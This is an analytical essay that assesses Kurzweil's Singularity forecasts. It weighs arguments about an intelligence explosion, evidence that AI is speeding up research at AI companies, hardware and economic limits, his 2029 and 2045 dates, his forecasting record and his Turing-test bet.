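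Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an explicit argument in his 2010 paper. He argues that people will create human-level AI and that this will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than any person. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++, he argues, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He accepts that a disaster or a decision to stop could prevent any of these steps. He also allows decades for each of the later steps, so a reader could accept his conclusion and still expect a much slower transition than Kurzweil does.

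People can get from AI to AI+ only if they created the AI by a method they can extend. Having children, for example, creates human-level intelligence but offers no way to go beyond it. Chalmers thought machine learning would probably be extendible, because people could soon improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer.

The step to AI++, David Chalmers's term for AI far more intelligent than humans, relies on his proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, and therefore 10% better at design, fifty generations multiply intelligence by about 117. This could take five years or five hundred, depending on how long each generation takes.

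Walsh, a computer scientist, expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway self-improvement was unlikely, partly because AI systems have often improved quickly at first and then met diminishing returns. If each generation improves by only half as much as the one before, a system may never get beyond twice its original intelligence, however often it redesigns itself. This example shows that endless self-improvement can have a ceiling, but not that AI is near one.

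Walsh also thinks Chalmers confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at learning. By 2016 deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but people had done the difficult work of improving deep learning, without help from the speech recognisers. The objection was a good one when each system did one task. Today's language models write programs and analyse experiments, so they can attempt to improve a learning algorithm. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the company's most recent models.

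The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an explosion requires very fast growth to continue through many doublings, and that such an unusual claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. Ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and resources are limited. Even if none of these obstacles is absolute, they could slow growth enough to end it well before machines became vastly more intelligent than people.

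Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance. In computer chess, for example, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead corresponds to a tenfold advantage in expected score at any level of play, so steady gains in rating points amount to exponential gains in the odds.

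Walsh makes the related point that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers and his critics have no agreed unit of intelligence, which is partly why their argument is hard to resolve. For the feedback loop, the useful metric is how quickly a system can produce a better one, which neither chess ratings nor IQ scores measure.

### Computers and experiments as limits

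AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need computers. A million AI systems doing this research might spend most of their time waiting for computers to run their tests. Whether this would stall the loop of machines improving machines depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input easily replaces the other and low when both are required.

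Suppose thinking and computing start out equally important to research, and thinking increases a thousandfold while computing stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, research output rises 266-fold. If it is 0.5, output nearly doubles, and no amount of additional thinking would raise it further than that doubling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the basic version, the two inputs were good substitutes, which would let an explosion continue on existing computers. In the other, which measured computing by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the best current models, they were complements. Which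 result holds therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Both estimates are uncertain because the data are patchy and cover only four companies over a decade.

Experiments in the physical world impose a stricter limit. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers choosing among many hypotheses, most of them useless. More intelligent researchers chose better, but their tests took just as long. Even one who chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as in software. A researcher who identified the best hypothesis 90% of the time was at most about nine times as fast as one who did so 10% of the time.

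That ceiling follows partly from how Luuk defines intelligence, since the simulated agents cannot invent a quicker test or combine several tests into one. The difference between slow and fast tests is more informative, because it suggests that machines could accelerate AI software long before they could accelerate medicine or nanotechnology, which Kurzweil's prediction also depends on.

A broader model by nine economists yields no firm conclusion. Two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it breaks the feedback into separate links and multiplies their strengths. They are least certain how much a more capable AI model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Acceleration could fade for lack of data, computing or experiments, or because AI models improved at research but at little else. They do not find the evidence for any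 of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Some mean any contribution of AI to its own development, which is already happening. Others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and still others mean AI development with no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term in the last sense, and says that the company has not reached that stage and that reaching it is not inevitable.

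### Signs of acceleration at AI companies

The most detailed evidence of feedback comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the researchers found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change.

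Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that estimate very uncertain. If the estimate is correct, AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold. People still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

Anthropic's employees informally estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, and they can be compatible with a much smaller overall effect. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only about 1.85 times as fast.

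The main estimate also warrants caution. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

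The finding still changed some forecasts. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Including unreleased Anthropic models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders who see only public models may notice an acceleration late.

OpenAI's graph of pretraining losses shows a steep acceleration in 2026 in one part of the process. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. On its own code, OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model that began producing major mathematical results.

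The change looks steeper because of the slow period before it. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through later stages of training and longer reasoning before they answered. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement.

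OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. Its data are therefore stronger evidence of faster progress than of feedback. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that could change quickly. He says AI could conceivably bring many advances in quick succession in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics, although he acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

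Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up by October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

Both accounts could be true. AI might have contributed a lot while the remaining problems got harder. This would be feedback without an explosion, because the overall rate would stay the same. Similarly, chip density kept doubling on schedule because a growing number of engineers worked on it.

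The volume of code is a poor guide to research progress. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR's *Notes* summarises a piece by METR's Thomas Kwa, who calculates from this figure, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents make each researcher more than twice as productive. The company as a whole gains less if other work holds it up.

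Another difficulty is that agents may make the easy improvements and leave the hard ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, adding more robots soon brings in few extra apples, but a taller robot can reach apples that the others can't. The Decoder describes a related measure from METR, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. For the loop to run without people, the horizon would have to rise to the cost of the most demanding research.

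### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's best-known trend measures what AI can do, without separating the causes of improvement. METR times human experts on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 197 days since the record began in 2019, or 3.6-fold growth a year. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, or about sevenfold growth a year.

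The shorter doubling time shows acceleration, but not which kind. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola does. Those data predate most of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, so they cannot show whether strong feedback has begun since.

The test has also become less useful as models have improved. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the leading model two months earlier, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so it failed too few to establish its upper limit. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

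Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at a program and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The timing suggests that a change of technique, rather than AI speeding up its own development, explains at least part of the faster trend.

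Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. In ordinary work, the models handle much shorter tasks than the extrapolated trend implies. In OpenAI's records, the length of tasks that models complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. Real projects have unclear goals and depend on other people's work, and tests that a computer can mark tend to leave out these difficulties. AI research is also a real project, so this gap affects how strong the feedback can be.

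### Why slow sectors hold back growth

Much faster productivity growth in the AI industry would not necessarily make the economy grow much faster. Total productivity growth is roughly the average of each industry's growth, weighted by its share of spending. If productivity grows by 40% a year in an industry with a tenth of all spending and by 1% everywhere else, total productivity grows by 4.9%. But if the industry keeps improving at that rate while its prices fall faster than the quantity it sells rises, its share of spending shrinks. Total growth drops to about 3% when the share is 5%, and to 1.4% when it is 1%.

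In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why services whose productivity grows slowly become more expensive relative to everything else and take up more of the economy. A string quartet needs the same four players and the same time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, yet its players' pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere. The same is true to some extent of health care, education and building work.

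The table shows how strong the limit can be if the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, machines do some of it at no cost, and the people they replace move to the remaining work.

| Share of work that machines do for free | Maximum increase in output |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Growth of 20% a year would multiply output about sixfold in a decade, so machines would have to be doing 84% of the work after ten years and 97% after twenty. In practice, people can buy more of what is cheap and less of what is expensive, so the work machines cannot do would limit growth less. If machines could do everything, including physical work, that limit would disappear. Growth would then depend on how fast machines could build more machines and supply them with energy and materials.

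### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, William Nordhaus uses this reasoning to look for early signs of a singularity. He considers two routes to explosive growth. On the demand side, people could spend more and more of their income on information goods, until the fastest-improving industries made up nearly the whole economy. On the supply side, computers and software could replace workers so easily that output no longer depended on a slowly growing labour force.

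Each route should show up in ordinary statistics well before growth explodes. On the demand side, Nordhaus checked whether spending was shifting towards the goods whose productivity rose fastest, and found that on the whole it was not. On the supply side, productivity and wage growth should be speeding up, capital should be growing faster than output, and capital owners should be receiving a rising share of income.

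Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Neither productivity growth nor wage growth had accelerated. In the United States, capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the levels his model requires. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

His tests are better suited to the question than a chart of computing prices, because they check whether cheap computing is replacing the inputs that hold back growth. Their weakness is that they extend past trends to a change that might come from a new kind of machine, and nearly all of his data come from before large language models. Someone who expects AI to replace workers suddenly would not expect these statistics to show signs of it a century in advance.

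### Productivity since the arrival of language models

American labour productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1995 to 2005, as the internet spread, then by 1.5% from 2005 to 2019 and 2% from 2019 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At 2% a year, output per hour takes 35 years to double. The price of computing fell steeply in all three periods, so cheaper computing has not produced accelerating growth in the economy as a whole.

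Building data centres can also raise output, but only by adding demand, as building anything else on the same scale would. The acceleration Kurzweil describes would have to come from higher productivity.

In 2005, Quiggin doubted that industries driven by information technology were large enough to transform the economy. His October 2026 article is titled *The Singularity has been postponed*.

Kurzweil could reply that official statistics miss much of the benefit, such as free services and better quality. They surely miss some of it, but if the economy were growing at 20% a year while the statistics showed 2%, they would have to miss nine-tenths of all growth. Households still spend most of their money on housing, food, transport and health care, which have improved at nowhere near 20% a year.

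For anyone who expects AI to raise productivity, delay is a better explanation for the weak growth so far. Factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but the main rise in American manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the new machines. Businesses may need to reorganise in a similar way to benefit from AI. If so, weak productivity growth in 2026 is a poor guide to the 2030s, but faster progress in the laboratory can also take years to change how most people live and work.

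## The dates 2029 and 2045

In 1999, Kurzweil first gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI, and in 2005 he first gave 2045 as the date of the Singularity. People can at least try to test whether an AI has reached human level. The 2045 date comes from a calculation about hardware, and some of its inputs could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### How Kurzweil calculated 2045

Kurzweil compares the computers the world makes in one year with all living human brains. AI Impacts has reconstructed his argument from passages in his 2005 book.

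1. A computer needs about 10¹⁶ cps to do what one human brain does, so ten billion people have the equivalent of 10²⁶ cps between them.
2. By 2030 the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps. A trillion dollars is a billion times as much money, so each year's new computers will match all human brains put together.
4. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps, so a trillion dollars will buy 10³⁵ cps.
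5. That is a billion times the power of all human brains, which Kurzweil considers profound enough to count as the Singularity.

The figures are not quite consistent. Kurzweil's formula in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives a date of about 2049 for the 10²⁶ level. For 2045 it gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps per $1,000, which would make a year's new computers 24 million times as powerful as humanity rather than a billion times. Going from 10¹⁷ cps in 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 would also require a doubling every five months, while the formula's doubling times for those years are eight to ten months. In his questions and answers from the same year, Kurzweil wrote that $1,000 would buy a thousand brains' worth of computing by 2030, which is about a hundred times the figure in step 3.

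A gap of four years matters little in a forecast made forty years ahead. But Kurzweil's formula has overestimated the growth of price-performance since 2005, which moves the date by much more than four years.

### The same calculation with later prices

Kurzweil's 2024 chart ends with a machine that delivers about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps per $1,000. The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* gives almost exactly the same figure for Nvidia's H100 chip, counting 8-bit calculations. From there, reaching 10²⁶ takes 39.5 doublings. At the sixteen-month doubling time that Kurzweil now reports, the date is

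2023 + 39.5 × (16/12) ≈ 2076.

Adjusting for inflation since 2005 brings the date forward by only about a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives doubling times of 2.1 and 2.5 years for two groups of graphics processors. Using those doubling times moves the date to 2106 or 2122.

On Kurzweil's newer trend, a trillion dollars would buy about 1.2 × 10²⁸ cps in 2045, or 120 times his estimate of the power of all human brains. Reaching a billion times that estimate would take about eight million trillion dollars, so higher spending could not make up the difference. Price-performance would instead have to double about every seven months from 2023 onwards.

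### Why a billion?

AI Impacts mainly objects that Kurzweil gives no reason for choosing a billion as the threshold. If the new computers built each year matched all of humanity, as he expected for the early 2030s, they could already transform the world. AI Impacts suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. But that would make 2045 the latest date for the disruption, and Kurzweil uses it as the expected date.

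The table shows how much depends on this choice. Both columns assume 10¹⁶ cps per brain and a trillion dollars of spending a year.

| A year's new computers compared with all human brains | Date from Kurzweil's 2005 formula | Date from his 2023 figure, doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 | 2036 |
| A thousand times | 2034 | 2049 |
| A million times | 2042 | 2062 |
| A billion times | 2049 | 2076 |

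Someone who chose a thousand as the threshold could therefore use the slower, more realistic trend and still arrive close to 2045. The calculation would still depend on an arbitrary threshold, since there is no more reason to choose a thousand than a billion.

AI Impacts also makes the smaller objection that Kurzweil counts the computers made in a year when he should count all those in use. This makes little difference, because if output doubles every year, all the computers ever made total only about twice the latest year's output. Another smaller objection is that he lists advantages machines have over brains, such as accuracy, without showing that machines are better overall.

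The objection about software is more serious. Kurzweil accepts that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He argues that knowledge of the brain is growing exponentially, so he expected models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and human-level software by the end of the decade. AI Impacts objects that he does not measure software progress in years or compare it with hardware progress, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

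### How much computing a brain does

Nobody has measured a brain's computing power in calculations per second, so Kurzweil has to estimate it. In the appendix he gives two figures. The lower one, 10¹⁶ cps, is for a computer that reproduces what each region of the brain does. The higher one is for a simulation of every neuron and connection:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 10² signals per second × 10³ calculations per signal = 10¹⁹ cps.

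The last factor accounts for most of the difference. In his 2001 talk for Edge, Kurzweil had estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ cps. The forum post multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 signals per second, which gives nearly the same result. That counts one calculation per signal, while the detailed simulation counts a thousand. The right number depends on how much of a neuron's chemistry a machine has to copy to think, which brain scientists do not know.

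Kurzweil also notes that some estimates are a hundred times lower than his, and Moravec's estimate from the retina was a thousand times lower. If the amount of computing $1,000 buys doubles every sixteen months from the 2023 figure, it reaches these estimates years apart.

| Estimate of one brain | cps | Date when $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹³ | 2018 |
| Lower estimates that Kurzweil mentions | 10¹⁴ | 2022 |
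| Kurzweil, reproducing what each region does | 10¹⁶ | 2031 |
| Kurzweil, simulating every connection | 10¹⁹ | 2045 |

Because growth is exponential, even a very large error in an estimate moves the date by a limited number of years. Kurzweil can fairly cite this in his defence, since an error of a factor of ten moves the date by only 3.3 doubling times. But the defence weakens as doubling times lengthen. The next table shows how far the date of the Singularity moves when one input changes.

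| Change to the calculation | Doubling every year | Every 16 months | Every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending of $10 trillion a year | 3 years earlier | 4 years earlier | 8 years earlier |
| A brain needs 10¹⁴ cps | 7 years earlier | 9 years earlier | 17 years earlier |
| A brain needs 10¹⁹ cps | 10 years later | 13 years later | 25 years later |
| Threshold of a million times humanity | 10 years earlier | 13 years earlier | 25 years earlier |

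A low estimate of the brain's computing power combined with a slow trend can give the same year as a high estimate combined with a fast trend.

### A different yardstick in 2024

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps the date but changes the measure, writing that we "will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045". If everyone extended their minds a millionfold, the total would be a million times today's human intelligence, which is a thousandth of the level he required in 2005. He has therefore lowered the threshold by up to about ten doublings, though he doesn't describe it as a change.

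The new target is much more affordable. On the sixteen-month trend, $1,000 will buy about 1,200 brains' worth of computing in 2045, so a millionfold extension would cost roughly $830,000 per person, or about $8,300 with the lower estimate of 10¹⁴ cps per brain. People could also share machines and pay only for the time they used.

The 2005 calculation counted every computer in the world, whether or not it was linked to a brain. The 2024 version counts only computing that extends a person's mind, so it also depends on brain implants or nanobots, which are progressing much more slowly than chips.

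### Molecules in a gas

To predict a particular year, Kurzweil also has to show that the pace of technology is regular. He agrees that nobody can predict which company or technical standard will win, and in 2005 he gave the example of three competing standards for wireless communication. But he argues that the overall result is predictable, just as we can predict how a gas will behave without knowing how each molecule will move.

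The comparison works when the parts vary independently. Suppose 10,000 research projects each make progress that typically differs from expectations by 50%. If they are independent, their average typically differs by only 0.5%, because good and bad luck nearly cancel. If instead the correlation between any two projects is 0.1, the typical error of the average is

50% × √(0.1 + 0.9/10,000) ≈ 16%,

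and adding another million projects would hardly reduce it. Technologies do have shared setbacks, such as the overheating that stopped clock speeds from rising.

Kurzweil thinks growth recovers from disruption, much as a gas returns to its old pressure after a brief disturbance. He writes in the appendix that after a recession the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without the recession. On this view, a bad decade would leave the date of the Singularity unchanged. If progress instead continues from the level it has reached, lost years are never made up and forecasting errors accumulate.

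### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2016) tested both possibilities in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, chemicals and solar panels. For each one, they went back to earlier years, estimated the trend from the previous five annual changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

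Forecasts were more accurate on average when they started from the latest cost instead of assuming a return to a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond therefore treat progress as a random walk with drift, in which the cost falls at a steady average rate but each year's surprise shifts everything that follows. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m annual changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost grows roughly in proportion to

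τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from new surprises, and the second from errors in measuring the trend. Surprises in consecutive years also tend to go in the same direction, which nearly doubles the squared error over long periods. The measured errors grew with time as the formula predicts.

The table applies the full version of the formula to all years of their price data for transistors and DRAM, the main type of computer memory. A typical error is one standard deviation, so about a third of outcomes would be further off. The last row goes beyond the 20 years they tested.

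| Years ahead | Typical error for transistors | Error in the date | Typical error for memory | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times | 2 years | 6 times | 4 years |
| 20 | 6 times | 4 years | 18 times | 6 years |
| 40 | 20 times | 6 years | 120 times | 11 years |

These results partly support Kurzweil. The costs of many technologies fall regularly enough that a forecaster can make useful predictions without knowing anything about individual projects. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher quoted in an NZ Herald profile of Kurzweil, objects that such trends don't always continue as people expect. Farmer and Lafond's data include several sudden changes of trend, but not enough to make forecasting useless.

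Hardware trends do not support a single date. Even with the right trend, someone in 2005 who predicted a level of computing for 2045 should have given a 95% range of about 12 years on either side, based on transistors, or about 21 years, based on memory. Kurzweil gave no range. He also assumed that growth would speed up, while Farmer and Lafond found that beyond about eleven years progress tended to be slightly slower than a constant trend implied, though they had less data for such long forecasts. Their ranges cover only the cost of hardware, so uncertainty about the brain and the threshold is additional.

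### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil often defends his method by pointing to his past predictions. He judged that 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct, which is 86%. РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) repeats the figure as a general measure of his accuracy.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, describes an outside check he organised. Nine volunteers rated 172 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on a five-point scale from true to false, and a separate group rated them through a website called Youtopia. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019 from the same book. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told the volunteers to judge only each prediction's accuracy, not how specific or obvious it was. Slashdot's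 *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

| Predictions | Judges | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 for 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | – | – |
| 172 for 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 172 for 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. He thought even 30% was much better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific. But nobody has a good way to calculate how many would come true by chance, and Armstrong did not ask other people to make predictions for comparison.

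Vague wording explains part of the gap between the score Kurzweil gave his predictions and the scores others gave them. He predicted that students lacking a computer would be "rarely an issue" in 2019, and the volunteers disagreed about this prediction more than any other. They could reasonably differ over whether "rarely" covered poor countries. Kurzweil was judging his own predictions, and a sympathetic judge will count many such statements as true.

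The score also depends on how a judge divides up the text. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true. This gives a score of 50% if the statements are counted separately, although the only surprising one was wrong. Other predictions depended on one another. If chips improve as expected, a dozen statements about different kinds of computer can all come true because of a single correct forecast.

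Some of the errors for 2019 were substantive. The volunteers unanimously rejected five predictions about three-dimensional phone calls and virtual reality that people could touch. A few others came true for the wrong reason. For example, Kurzweil had expected most teaching to take place remotely, which happened in 2020 because of the pandemic. Armstrong had told the volunteers to ignore the pandemic.

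A reader commenting on Armstrong's first assessment noticed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps, for example, became good enough for everyday use only shortly before 2019. This pattern is more encouraging for his 2029 prediction, which depends mainly on software, than for his 2045 prediction, which he now says requires nanobots in the brain.

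### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950. Judges exchange typed messages with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the winner chooses a charity to receive it. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

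Turing left many details open, including how long the conversations should last and how skilled the judges should be. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) sets out the rules that the two men agreed on. A committee chooses three judges and three human contestants whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the three people and the computer for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. All the contestants may lie about themselves.

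To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people. This second condition is demanding, because even a computer that the judges could not tell from a person would be ranked by chance and would sometimes fail.

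The committee can hold a test early if someone pays for it, and otherwise it holds a final test in 2029. Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer passes before the end of that year. The human contestants and judges must have no machine enhancements, so Kapor cannot lose because of the performance of someone with a brain implant.

Kurzweil expected a long period of doubtful claims that a computer had passed the Turing test. One came in 2014, when the organisers of a competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Kurzweil talked to it, found it lacking and did not claim that his prediction had come true.

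A much stronger result came in 2025. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, had people chat with a person and a computer at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56% with the same instructions. GPT-4o, without these instructions, reached only 21%, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

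These models passed the Turing test in roughly the form Turing described. Kapor's version is harder, mainly because it is longer. In two hours, a judge can return to earlier answers, teach the contestant something new and check whether it has learned it, or ask for a long piece of reasoning. The judges will also have had years to learn how chatbots write.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect Kurzweil to win. In September 2025, the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) had a probability of 85%, from 524 forecasters. On a related question about when an AI will first pass a long test with well-informed judges who try hard to expose it, the median answer was April 2029, with a range from September 2026 to December 2033.

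### Whether AI is on course for human level by 2029

Passing the Turing test is only one standard for human-level AI. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that machines would match "the range and subtlety of human intelligence", and he now also describes general AI as a computer that can do any job a person can. AI could meet one of these standards years before another.

AI has already surpassed human level in some fields. When Kurzweil's 2024 book came out, the NZ Herald's profile noted that no machine had yet discovered its own mathematical theorem. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points.

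This uneven progress fits what Kurzweil expected. He writes in the 2024 book that a computer taking the Turing test will have to seem less intelligent than it is in many areas, because a contestant who solved any mathematical problem instantly would obviously be a machine. He thinks that by the time AI matches people at their best skills, it will be far ahead of them at most others.

The remaining gaps are in work that is long, poorly defined or physical. People still direct research at AI companies, and models complete much shorter tasks in ordinary work than on tests that a computer can mark. Human-level AI has existed since 2025 if the term means a system that most people cannot distinguish from a person in a short conversation, but it did not exist in December 2026 if the term means a system that can replace a person in any job.

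Expert opinion has moved much closer to Kurzweil's date of 2029. He recalls that after he first announced it, participants at a Stanford conference expected human-level AI to take about a hundred years. A 2018 survey still gave a date around 2060. While he was writing early drafts of the 2024 book, the Metaculus forecast was between the 2040s and the 2050s. By May 2022 it had reached 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, once dismissed the prediction but said in 2024 that it "no longer looks so silly".

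The size of these shifts is also a reason for caution, because a forecast that moves by more than a decade in two years was very uncertain to begin with and could move back. Experts have often been wrong about particular advances in AI. In October 2014 the MIT scientist Tomaso Poggio said that describing the content of a picture was one of the hardest things for a machine to do, and he thought it was at least twenty years away. The following month, Google demonstrated a system that could do it.

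Kurzweil deserves credit for choosing 2029 when most researchers thought it absurdly early. His reasons have held up less well than the date. The software did not come from scanning the brain, and companies spent far more than $1,000 on the necessary computing.

Kurzweil has not changed either date. ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported in September that he still expected human-level AI around 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. Keeping 2029 is reasonable, since AI has progressed about as fast as he predicted, but keeping 2045 is harder to justify. Putting his own later figures into the original calculation moves the date from 2049 to 2076, and he has kept 2045 only by changing what he measures.

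## What changes at the singularity and how much of it can be foreseen

People could correctly predict the date of the Singularity and still know little about life afterwards. Besides faster progress, Kurzweil expects most thinking to move from brains, which cannot grow, to machines that can enlarge and redesign themselves. He sees this as the latest in a series of similar shifts that began soon after the Big Bang.

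### The six epochs

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to what stores and processes information.

| Epoch | Where the information is | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | Carbon compounds complex enough for life |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Animals with senses and nervous systems |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons | Abstract thought and, with the help of hands, tools |
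| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software | Machines that master the methods of human intelligence |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together | Intelligence that spreads beyond the Earth |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | – |

Each epoch uses the methods of the one before it to create something new, a process Kurzweil calls indirection. DNA, for example, produced brains, which can think even though DNA cannot. Later epochs also move faster. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that evolution added roughly a cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months.

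The first four epochs summarise the past, and the last two are forecasts. The earlier transitions are weak evidence that the merger will follow, although listing all the epochs together makes it look like the next step in a sequence. Each transition so far happened in its own way. Natural selection produced brains without any plan, whereas engineers would have to bring about the merger deliberately.

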